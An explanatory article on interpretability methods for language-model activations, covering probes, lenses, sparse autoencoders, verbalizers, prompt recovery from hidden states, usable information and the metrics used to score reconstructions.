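# Reading a language model's internal states without losing information

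## What it means to read a model's internal state

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers, which together make up its internal state. These numbers result from training, and nobody assigns them meanings. Interpretability is the study of what they represent. Much of the practical work is building readouts, which are procedures that turn an internal state into something a person can check, such as a label, a ranked list of words or a paragraph of English. A copy of the numbers would lose nothing, but nobody could read it. Any readout that a person can use leaves something out, and it is hard to say how much that matters, partly because researchers use "preserves information" to mean several different things.

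### From text to activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from them and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. Its length depends on the model. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) uses Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model with 34 layers and 2,560 numbers per vector. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses two Llama models, with 2,048 and 4,096 numbers per vector.

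If each word is one token, Gemma-3-4B-it computes 8 × 34 = 272 activations for the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". These activations differ a good deal in what they can hold, because in models of this type a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026). The vectors at "Dallas" therefore cannot reflect the word "is". Only the vectors at "is" can draw on the whole sentence, through attention, the part of each layer that moves information from earlier positions to later ones.

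What a vector encodes also depends on its layer. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a vector at the first layer encodes little more than the identity of its own token. At the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are its prediction of the next token.

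The activation at "is", somewhere in the upper half of the stack, may carry traces of words the model has already processed, including Dallas, and some preparation for the coming word, Austin. It may also carry a fact that appears in neither the input nor the output, Texas, though a model could have memorised the pairing of Dallas and Austin and skipped Texas. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reported that its own Claude 3.5 Haiku does take the intermediate step. Researchers found an internal representation of Texas, and when they swapped it for one of California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Anthropic added that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

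### What goes in and what comes out

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict one property from an activation. To build one for the Dallas case, they would collect the activations at the last token of many such sentences, label each with the correct state, and fit a function from vector to label. The function is usually linear, meaning it computes a separate weighted sum of the vector's numbers for each candidate state and picks the state with the highest sum. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), the probes had to pick the right entity out of 100, so random guessing would be correct 1% of the time. For questions that chain several relations, only the last token consistently held all the intermediate entities.

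A probe detects only properties that someone has labeled. A probe for states, run on the Dallas activation, gives no information about cities or the next word. A probe also cannot show that the model uses the property it detects. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, stress that probing finds only correlations, a problem neuroscientists had already encountered when they trained classifiers on brain activity.

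Projecting an activation onto the vocabulary needs no labels. The model already has a procedure for turning its final vector into word scores, and the logit lens applies that procedure to a vector from an earlier layer. However, layers do not all store content in the same format, and the logit lens tends to give gibberish at early layers. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, of Gurnee and colleagues corrects for this mismatch by first multiplying the vector by a matrix that describes how a small change at that layer alters the final vectors, on average over a thousand prompts. Its results are still noisy in roughly the first third of the layers.

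Either lens turns an activation into a ranked list of tokens. Zahedi and colleagues applied the J-lens to the Dallas sentence in Gemma-3-4B-it, with "Fact:" in front of it. At "is", the top word is Texas at layer 25, Dallas from layer 26 to 30, and Austin from layer 31 on. The inferred fact, a word from the input and the next word all appear at the same position, but at different layers. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) suggests Dallas should be harder to find there. It reports that at the last token of multi-step questions, the inferred entities can still be decoded but the entity named in the prompt rarely can. One prompt in one small model is weak evidence against that finding. A lens's list leaves out any concept that has no single token of its own, and it doesn't show how the words relate. With "Texas" at the top, a reader cannot tell whether the model represents Texas as the state containing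 Dallas, as a candidate answer or as a loose association.

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. Its encoder turns the input into a code, and its decoder reconstructs the input from the code as closely as possible. Copying would be trivial if the code could be as large as the input, so designers restrict the code, traditionally by making it smaller. This forces the network to find a concise description of the input (Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*).

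A sparse autoencoder restricts the code differently. The code may have a great many entries, but only a few of them may be active for any one activation. Each entry *i* comes with a direction *d*ᵢ, a fixed vector as long as the activation, and the decoder adds up the active ones, each multiplied by its weight *c*ᵢ:

*reconstruction* = *c*₁*d*₁ + *c*₂*d*₂ + … (only a few *c*ᵢ differ from zero)

Researchers call the full set of directions the dictionary. For the Dallas activation, the active entries might include one for Texas and one for capital cities. The method takes an activation and returns a short list of weights and a rebuilt activation, which lacks whatever the chosen directions cannot reconstruct. The output also doesn't include what the directions mean, because training rewards only reconstruction. A person or another model has to name each direction afterwards, typically by looking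 at the texts on which it is most active. Šekrst and Geld point out that the name may describe something that only correlates with what the direction does.

A verbalizer is a language model trained to describe an activation in prose. Researchers insert the activation into the verbalizer's prompt where a token's vector would normally go. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train the verbalizer together with a reconstructor, a second model that turns the description back into an activation, so that the rebuilt activation comes close to the original. The pair is an autoencoder whose code is ordinary English. For the Dallas activation, the description might mention a factual question about state capitals, with Texas as the state and Austin about to follow. A sentence can express relations that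 a word list cannot, but it can leave out information in the activation, and it does not show which part of the vector led to which phrase. The verbalizer can also invent details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such inventions confabulations and found them at a substantial rate.

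A generative model of activations gives no description at all. Luo and colleagues trained theirs on one billion activations from web text. They mixed each real activation *z*₀ with random noise *ε*,

*z*ₜ = (1 − *t*) *z*₀ + *t* *ε*, with *t* between 0 and 1,

and the network learned to undo the mixing. To generate a new activation, it starts from pure noise at *t* = 1 and works back to *t* = 0 in small steps. The result resembles a real activation statistically, but it has no connection with Dallas or any other input. One can also start at *t* = 0.5 from a half-noised copy of the Dallas activation, in which case the network fills in what the noise destroyed and returns a plausible neighbour of the original. A vector comes out in both cases, with no label attached, and a person needs some other readout to interpret it. The use of such a model lies in what it has learned about which states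 normally occur, something that a probe or a word list does not supply.

### Changing a state

Readouts leave the model's run untouched. Steering interferes with it: researchers add a chosen vector to an activation while the model is running and watch how the output changes. If *h* is the activation and *d* a direction of length 1, the edited activation is

*h*′ = *h* + *α* ‖*h*‖ *d*,

where ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h* and *α* sets the strength of the push. The direction often comes from a readout, for example the J-lens's direction for "California" or a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Strength has a price. A hard push takes the activation away from anything the model normally computes, and the text deteriorates; one example from Luo and colleagues goes round and round the same few words.

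A swap is similar to steering, but it removes the activation's component along one word's direction and adds a component along another's. Zahedi and colleagues swapped Texas for California in the Dallas sentence, at the token "Dallas" in layer 21, and Gemma's answer changed from Austin (92% probability) to Sacramento (89%). When they made the same swap in layer 25 at the last token, "is", where the J-lens ranks Texas first, the model answered "California". They conclude that the model computes the capital from the representation of Texas at "Dallas", and that the representation of Texas at the last token is readable but isn't used to find the answer.

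### Three meanings of "preserves information"

Sometimes "without losing information" means that someone with only the readout could recover the input text or the activation itself. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou et al., 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, different prompts lead to different activations with probability one. It also gives an algorithm that rebuilds the prompt from the activations at a single layer. Working from left to right, the algorithm tries vocabulary tokens at each position until one produces the observed vector, within a small tolerance. A prompt of *T* tokens takes at most *T* times the vocabulary size in steps, which is 800,000 for eight tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000. Together, the activations across the Dallas sentence therefore determine its exact wording. But the proof doesn't make them understandable to a person,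 and the algorithm needs the vectors at every position, while most readouts get only one.

Others use "reading a model's internal state" to mean that a particular reader can extract particular facts from it. The reader might be a linear probe, a person with no training in the field, or another language model. One reader may be unable to extract a fact that another finds easily, so formal definitions of usable information always specify the reader.

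The remaining meaning concerns the target model, the one whose states are under study. The test is to turn the readout back into a vector, substitute it for the original activation, run the remaining layers, and check whether the model behaves as before. Luo and colleagues did this at nearly every token of 2,048 text passages with the larger of their Llama models. Reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder raised the model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting the next token, by 0.20. Those from the generative model, which started from half-noised copies of the activations, raised it by 0.05. These are averages over ordinary text, so a small increase could hide the complete loss of a fact that rarely affects the next token.

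The Dallas sentence shows that a readout can satisfy some of these meanings and fail another. Suppose the readout for the activation at "is" were the prompt itself. Anyone with a copy of the model could run it on the prompt and recover the activation exactly, and the model would behave identically with the recomputed activation in place. Yet a reader couldn't learn from this readout whether the model has worked out that Dallas is in Texas. The reader could look up that fact in an atlas, but this wouldn't show whether the model had worked it out.

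Suppose the readout is only the word "Texas", the J-lens's top word at layer 25. The reader immediately learns the inferred fact but can't recover the prompt, because a sentence about Houston or El Paso might well give the same word. The model would also probably behave differently if its vector were rebuilt from "Texas" alone. After the swap at this position, it named the state of California instead of a capital, so the rebuilt vector would more likely lead it to say "Texas" than "Austin". Zahedi and colleagues did not run that exact test.

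A model's behaviour can also stay the same when the facts in its internal state change. Zahedi and colleagues copied the whole activation at the last token from a sentence about Oakland into the Dallas run, and the answer changed when they did this at layer 25 or above. At that depth, the vector at "is" largely determines the next word. An activation from a sentence about Houston should therefore leave the answer as "Austin", and a test that checked only the next word would not detect the swap. But someone who read that activation to find out which city the sentence named could well conclude that it was Houston.

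## Information a state contains and information a reader can extract

Under the standard definition in information theory, an activation nearly always contains a given fact. That definition assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, so a real reader may be unable to extract the fact.

### Mutual information

Let *Y* be a property that varies from prompt to prompt, such as the US state in which a named city lies, and let *R* be an activation. The entropy of *Y*,

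*H*(*Y*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*),

is the average uncertainty about *Y*, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an even choice among 50 states has log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. Write *H*(*Y* | *R*) for the uncertainty that remains, on average, once someone knows *R*. Mutual information is the difference:

*I*(*Y*; *R*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *R*).

The mutual information is the full 5.6 bits if the activation always identifies the US state, and 0 if it never helps identify it.

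Processing *R* cannot increase this quantity, a result called the data-processing inequality. For any function *c*, *I*(*Y*; *c*(*R*)) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *R*), because anyone who has *R* can compute *c*(*R*). In a language model with fixed weights, the prompt *S* determines every activation, so *I*(*Y*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *S*) when *R* is an activation. No activation can therefore hold more information about *Y* than the prompt does.

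In the Dallas sentence, an activation can encode Texas even though the prompt never mentions it. This adds no information beyond the prompt, because mutual information is defined for a reader who already knows how prompts and labels go together, and such a reader can infer Texas from the word "Dallas".

### Different prompts, different states

An activation holds as much information as the prompt if the model never maps two different prompts to the same vector. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) assumed that BERT, an older model that reads a sentence in both directions, never gives two sentences the same vector. They reasoned that a coincidence is infinitely unlikely because there are uncountably many vectors and only countably many sentences. If so, BERT's vectors for a sentence hold exactly as much information about its grammar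 as the sentence does.

For decoder-only transformers, which process text strictly from left to right, Nikolaou and colleagues replaced the assumption with a proof in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They assume a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, and components that are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. The initial weights must come from a continuous random distribution, such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one, any two different prompts *s* and *s*′ have different vectors at their last token:

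*s* ≠ *s*′ implies *r*(*s*; *θ*) ≠ *r*(*s*′; *θ*),

where *θ* stands for the trained weights and *r* for the final vector at the last position.

The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the weights:

*h*(*θ*) = ‖*r*(*s*; *θ*) − *r*(*s*′; *θ*)‖².

The function *h* is real-analytic because every component is. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a plane. One choice of weights that gives the two prompts different last vectors rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in their last token, the weights can make the last vector depend only on that token and its position. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy the first mismatched token to the end. Randomly drawn weights therefore have zero probability of giving the two prompts the same last vector.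 This extends to all pairs because there are finitely many prompts up to the maximum length.

Nikolaou and colleagues show that, with probability one, trained weights also avoid collisions, where two different inputs produce the same state. The weights that cause collisions take up no volume in the space of possible weights, and a gradient step never moves a region that has volume into one that has none. Someone who sets the weights by hand can still produce a collision, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding.

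The theorem establishes only that the vectors differ, and a difference in the twentieth decimal place would satisfy it. To measure the distances in practice, the same researchers took 100,000 prompts from web text, Wikipedia and code and compared the last-token vectors of every pair, about five billion in total. With a collision threshold of 0.000001, they found no collisions in any of the models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared all the results. They again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

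### Recovering the prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues call their recovery algorithm SIPIT. It uses gradients to choose which candidate tokens to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's activations, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates in random order also recovered every token but took over an hour per prompt. An earlier gradient-based method for finding prompts recovered none of the 100 prompts.

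In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski search over continuous vectors and choose a real token only at the end of the search for each position. Working from GPT-2 Small's last-layer activations, their method recovered all ten tokens for 66.9% of prompts in its standard setting and 97.5% in a more thorough setting, which used twice as many steps and up to 10,000 candidate tokens per position instead of 2,000. Most errors were on very common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, whose embeddings have many close neighbours. It recovered names and technical terms almost perfectly. On 100 of these prompts, SIPIT made no errors and was about 47 times faster than the thorough setting. The vectors determine the prompt in all these experiments, so the failures come from the search.

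### Finite precision, noise and single states

Computers store numbers with finite precision, so the theorem cannot hold exactly for a model that runs on one. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has at most 2^65,536 possible values. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible vectors, and some prompts must share a vector. This hardly matters in practice because nearly all of those prompts are gibberish. Coarser weights don't seem to matter much either. Nikolaou and colleagues stored two models with 4 bits per weight, without rounding the activations, and still recovered all 50 of their ten-token test prompts, trying less than 0.22% of the vocabulary per token on average.

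Noise in the activations is more of a threat to recovery. SIPIT provably succeeds as long as the error at each position is less than half the smallest distance between the vectors that any two candidate tokens would produce there. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, tested noise as a privacy measure. The attacker sees the noisy vector at a prompt's last token and tries to pick the prompt from a list of candidates, which is easier than reconstructing it without a list. None of the 1,536 ways of adding Gaussian noise gave moderate protection against an attacker who knows the noise distribution while leaving the model reasonably able to predict the next token. Strong noise does prevent recovery. An inverter that recovered 94% of GPT-2 prefixes from clean states recovered 0% under one of these schemes.

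How well noise hides a prompt also depends on what the attacker knows. In Mistral-7B, Bell concentrated the noise in 128 directions where the differences between prompts are large relative to their effect on prediction. An attacker who compared vectors by ordinary distance then found the right prompt only 7% of the time, compared with 93 to 95% for other kinds of noise that damaged the model's predictions about as much. An attacker who knew which directions were noisy found the right prompt every time by ignoring them and using the rest of the vector.

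The theorem guarantees that the last-token vector identifies the prompt, but a readout that gets only that vector cannot use SIPIT to recover the prompt. Trying every possible eight-token prompt from a vocabulary of 100,000 would take 10⁴⁰ trials. Bell describes SIPIT as recovering a prompt from one state, but Nikolaou and colleagues explicitly leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

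Even with these limits, "the information is there" is a weak claim. In exact arithmetic, the activation at the end of the Dallas sentence contains every property that the prompt determines, including the number of vowels in it and whether the city it names has an ice hockey team. It contains Texas even if the model has never associated Dallas with Texas. Mutual information also doesn't distinguish one layer from another. Ivanova and colleagues note that if each input has its own vector at every layer, a powerful enough probe that can extract a feature from one layer can extract it from all the others, a problem neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the model's representations.

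### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, avoid this conclusion by building the reader into the definition. Let *V* be the set of prediction rules that the reader may use, for example all linear probes. A rule *f* takes an activation and assigns a probability to each possible value of *Y*. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the best average score that any allowed rule can achieve:

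*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *R*) = inf over *f* in *V* of the average of −log₂ *f*[*R*](*Y*).

The score is 0 when the rule gives the true value a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Let *H*ᵥ(*Y*) be the best score without seeing the activation. The usable information is then

*I*ᵥ(*R* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *R*).

If *V* contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. If *V* contains only linear predictions of a numerical target with a fixed Gaussian spread, it is the amount of the target's variance that the predictions explain. The result is never negative because the reader may always ignore the activation.

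Restricting the reader also makes the information it can extract easier to estimate. Mutual information is hard to measure for vectors with thousands of entries. Xu and colleagues prove that if the set of rules the reader may use is simple enough, the error of an estimate from *N* examples shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*N*. Larger sets of rules need more data because a flexible rule can fit chance patterns in the sample.

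An example with two fair coins can show the difference between the information a state contains and the information a reader can extract. Let *a* and *b* be independent fair coin flips, each recorded as +1 or −1, and suppose the activation is the pair (*a*, *b*). The target is the product *ab*, which is +1 when the coins match and −1 when they differ. These two values are equally likely, so the target has an entropy of 1 bit. The pair determines the target completely, so the activation contains 1 bit of information about it.

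A linear reader gets none of it. Such a reader computes *z* = *ua* + *vb* + *w*, with weights *u*, *v* and *w* of its choice, and gives +1 a probability of 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*). Its score in each case is log₂(1 + *e*^(−*abz*)). Since *a*² = *b*² = 1,

*abz* = *ub* + *va* + *w·ab*,

and each of these terms averages zero over the four possible pairs. The score is a convex function of *abz*, so its average is at least its value at the average, which is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The reader can reach 1 bit by always answering 50%, and no choice of weights does better. Its usable information is therefore 0.

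A linear reader would look better if it were scored on accuracy. A linear rule that answers +1 only when both coins are +1 gets three of the four cases right and fails when both are −1. But at any level of confidence, the penalty for that one mistake is at least as large as the total gain on the other three. A reader that can multiply computes *ab*, gives the correct answer a probability of 1 and extracts the full bit.

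Now suppose the model's next layer multiplies the two numbers and stores the product as a third. The linear reader can then get arbitrarily close to the full bit by putting all its weight on the product. The mutual information is 1 bit both before and after this layer.

| Activation | Mutual information with *ab* | Usable by a linear reader | Usable by a reader that can multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
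| (*a*, *b*) | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| (*a*, *b*, *ab*) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| *a* alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Processing can increase usable information, so the data-processing inequality does not hold for it. Xu and colleagues give the example of decryption: an encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with the sender's plans, but a human reader can use only the plain text. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about neural networks, where a highly nonlinear encoding can hold much information that a restricted reader cannot use. A rise in usable information from one layer to the next can therefore be evidence that the model has computed something, and mutual information can never provide such evidence.

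Labels can become easier to extract from one layer to the next even when the layers are untrained, so such a rise isn't conclusive evidence that training caused it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, compared a trained ELMo, a language model from before transformers became dominant, with a copy whose layers above the word embeddings had random weights. They measured how many bits it takes to transmit the correct labels to someone who has the vectors, so a smaller number means the labels are easier to extract. For parts of speech, the number fell from 462,000 bits at the embeddings to 294,000 after the first random layer and 192,000 after the first trained one. Much of that drop comes from mixing in neighbouring words, which a layer does even with random weights. Random weights helped far less with labelling phrases such as noun phrases,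 where the number fell from 1,149,000 bits to 1,081,000, compared with 570,000 for the trained layer.

### How powerful a probe should be

The two-coin example also shows why researchers disagree about probes. A probe that can multiply will recover *ab* from the pair (*a*, *b*) even if the model never computed it. But a linear probe can't recover *ab* from that pair, and the model's next layer may be about to use it.

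Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for whether a probe is learning a task itself rather than reading the answers from a model's representations. They probed ELMo for parts of speech, using 45 categories. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random category and kept it the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always count as a verb. Nothing in ELMo's training would lead it to encode these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its extra 0.1 points on the real task may come from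 its greater capacity. When they cut its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, it still scored 97.2% on the real labels, and its selectivity rose to 16.6.

Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, presents them as a baseline for probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to two current open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict whether copying a state from the model's written reasoning into another run will recover the answer. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the success labels among states at the same position. Beating this control is better evidence than raw accuracy because it rules out position alone as the explanation.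 All 50 probes in the main analysis beat it, by an average of 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

Low selectivity is harder to interpret. The control task assigns random labels to words, and activations encode word identity, so the control score partly measures how easily a probe can extract that identity. Hewitt and Liang saw signs of this in ELMo, whose first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because word identity is easier to extract from the first layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a clearer case. Its probe, which elicits labels through prompts, reached 74.48% on a control task. That score would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the study's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation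 is that the representation can contribute to the control score even when the labels are random.

Pimentel and colleagues reject the idea of weakening probes at all. A probe's average logarithmic error *H*_*q*(*Y* | *R*) can never be lower than the true remaining uncertainty, so

*I*(*Y*; *R*) ≥ *H*(*Y*) − *H*_*q*(*Y* | *R*).

Every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the best probe gives the tightest one. If the aim is to measure mutual information, restricting the probe only makes the estimate worse. "Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" also objects to penalising memorisation, since knowing a language involves memorising many words.

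Pimentel and colleagues compare BERT's vectors with vectors that depend only on the word, not its context, instead of using a control task. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two kinds of control are equivalent if the control is random. In Pimentel and colleagues' experiments, BERT predicted parts of speech better than the word-only vectors in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish it did worse, by 4.2% of the total uncertainty. Their theory rules this out, because BERT's vectors determine the word and so must hold at least as much information as the word-only vectors. They attribute the negative result to probes that cannot learn the relationship from limited data. This weakens the case for measuring mutual information, since the results from even their strongest probes partly reflected how easy the information was to extract. They acknowledge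 this and recommend that future work define ease of extraction properly.

Voita and Titov's description length is one such definition. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message, but Bob doesn't have the probe, so its cost has to count as well. In the online version of the code, Alice sends a first batch of *t*₁ labels without compression. Both of them train the same probe on that batch, Alice uses it to compress the next batch, and they retrain on everything sent so far. With *K* possible labels, the total is

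*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ(next batch of labels | its activations),

where *p*ᵢ is the probe after round *i*. A probe that learns the rule from a few examples gives a short total, and one that needs most of the data gives a long one. A second version, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly, and its results closely agree.

Description length can distinguish real labels from random ones where accuracy fails to. At ELMo's embedding layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on real parts of speech and 96.3% on the random labels, but the description length, measured with the online code, was 173,000 bits for the real labels and 302,000 for the random ones. At that layer, accuracy gave the wrong ordering in eight of ten probe designs, while description length gave the right one in all ten. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*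 (2026) still uses probes of this kind.

Description length also gives a graded answer for the coins. Suppose an activation consists of 4,096 coins and the target is the product of two of them. If Alice and Bob agree in advance to use products of pairs, Alice needs only 23 bits to tell Bob which of about 8.4 million pairs it is, and Bob can then work out every label. If she has to send the labels one by one, 1,000 labels take 1,000 bits. The short message depends on the agreement to use products, so description length still involves a choice of reader. It measures the reader's complexity in bits, and the number of bits depends on which rules the reader starts with.

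Ivanova and colleagues argue that a probe's power should depend on the research question. If the question is whether a feature can be predicted from an activation at all, there is no reason to limit the probe. If the question is whether later layers could use the feature, the probe should resemble what those layers can compute. A linear probe only approximates this, because most of the transformations between layers are nonlinear. When the question is what the model itself has inferred, a powerful reader is most likely to mislead if it can supply the answer itself. For example, a verbalizer that detects "Dallas" in an activation can add "Texas" from its own training, even if the target model has never made the connection.

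## How to measure what a reconstruction loses

Researchers can score a reconstruction without naming a property in advance, which they must do to measure usable information. They turn the readout back into a vector and compare it with the original activation. But any way of comparing two vectors gives some differences more weight than others, and the differences it weights most may not be the ones that matter to the model or to a person.

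### Squared error, cosine and variance explained

Let *h* be an activation and *ĥ* its reconstruction. The squared error adds up the squared differences between their entries:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² = Σ (*h*ᵢ − *ĥ*ᵢ)².

An error of 50 could be tiny or enormous, depending on how long the activations are. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) therefore divides by the error of someone who always guesses the mean activation *h̄*:

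FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²).

A perfect copy scores 1, guessing the mean scores 0, and anything worse than guessing the mean scores below 0.

Cosine similarity compares only directions:

cos(*h*, *ĥ*) = *h* · *ĥ* / (‖*h*‖ ‖*ĥ*‖).

It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1 before they train or score their autoencoder. If the reconstruction also has length 1, then

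‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² = ‖*h*‖² + ‖*ĥ*‖² − 2 *h* · *ĥ* = 2 − 2 cos(*h*, *ĥ*).

Squared error and cosine now rank all reconstructions the same way, and neither depends on the activation's length. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out this loss of magnitude in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. They also prove that information cannot improve the best achievable score if it leaves the average state unchanged. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues substitute a reconstruction for an activation in a running model, they rescale it to the original's length, which the description does not provide. The length can matter because a longer vector changes direction less when a later layer adds something to it.

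Ignoring length also helps because a few tokens have activations far longer than the rest, and their errors can dominate the average. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) found that in layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error.

A high cosine can mean very little if all activations have a large part in common. Suppose they have length 1 and their mean has length 0.9. A readout that always returns the mean scaled to length 1 gets an average cosine of 0.9. Its average squared error is 2 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, while the variance is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so its FVE is −0.05. Some published figures for "explained variance" have a similar problem. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* notes that its version, which follows common usage, doesn't subtract the mean and so gives the share of squared length recovered. In this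 example, always guessing the mean itself would score 0.81 on that measure and 0 on FVE.

### The splice test

In a splice test, researchers replace *h* with *ĥ* in the running model and record how much the loss rises. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Luo and colleagues measured a rise of 0.20 for a sparse autoencoder, which means that the model typically gave the correct token about 18% less probability. For their generative model, the figure was about 5%. The comparison is uneven, because the sparse autoencoder described each activation with about 50 active entries, while the generative model started from a noisy copy of all 4,096 numbers.

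Many papers convert the rise in loss into a percentage called loss recovered. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) defines it with three runs: one with the original activation, one with the reconstruction, and one with the activation set to zero.

Loss recovered = (*L*_zero − *L*_reconstructed) / (*L*_zero − *L*_original)

Setting a whole layer's activations to zero usually ruins the model's predictions, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. If the loss is 2.3 with the original activations, 12.3 with zeros and 2.8 with the reconstruction, the score is 95%, even though the model gives the correct token 39% less probability.

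*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) also reports the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the reconstruction. This measures how much the predictions changed, regardless of the actual next token. The loss can stay the same if the reconstruction happens to improve some predictions while making others worse. KL divergence is never negative, so these changes can't cancel out.

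A splice can also do no damage even though the reconstruction has lost a fact. The model may not use the fact at that position, as with the readable but unused "Texas" at the end of the Dallas sentence. Or a later layer may copy the fact from another token.

### An example in which the measures disagree

Suppose a hypothetical state has 100 independent coordinates, each following a bell curve around zero. The first 99 have variance 1 and the last has variance 0.1, so the total variance is 99.1. The model's answer to one yes/no question depends only on whether the last coordinate is positive. Later layers use 69 of the first 99 coordinates for other purposes and never read the remaining 30.

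A reconstruction that copies everything except the last coordinate loses the answer, yet its FVE is 1 − 0.1/99.1 = 0.999. Dropping the 30 unread coordinates instead lowers the FVE to 1 − 30/99.1 = 0.70 but doesn't change the model's behavior. A readout that keeps only the sign of the last coordinate, a single bit, gives the answer every time and has an FVE of 0.0006.

| What the reconstruction keeps | FVE | Typical cosine | Yes/no answer | Rest of the model's output |
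|---|---|---|---|---|
| All but the deciding coordinate | 0.999 | 0.9995 | lost | unchanged |
| All but the 30 unread coordinates | 0.70 | 0.84 | kept | unchanged |
| Only the sign of the deciding coordinate | 0.0006 | 0.03 | kept | ruined |

The splice test handles the 30 unread coordinates correctly, but it detects the lost answer only if the question comes up often enough in the test text. If the model falls back on even odds, its loss rises by ln 2 = 0.69 each time. If the question comes up at one token in 1,000, the average loss rises by 0.0007, too little to notice next to the rises of 0.05 and 0.20 above.

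Scoring each coordinate separately would reveal that one had been dropped. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines recovery this way, dividing the error for each feature by that feature's own variance. The dropped coordinate then scores 0, however small its variance. But this requires a list of the features, and nobody has one for a trained language model.

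Real models have directions that resemble the deciding coordinate. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. At layer 25, the probe's direction accounted for 1.01% of the variance in one task and 0.67% in another, while the strongest direction at right angles to it accounted for 33% and 36%. A reconstruction could omit the truth direction and lose only about 0.01 of FVE. The omission might not change the model's behavior, since a probe's direction may only correlate with what the model uses.

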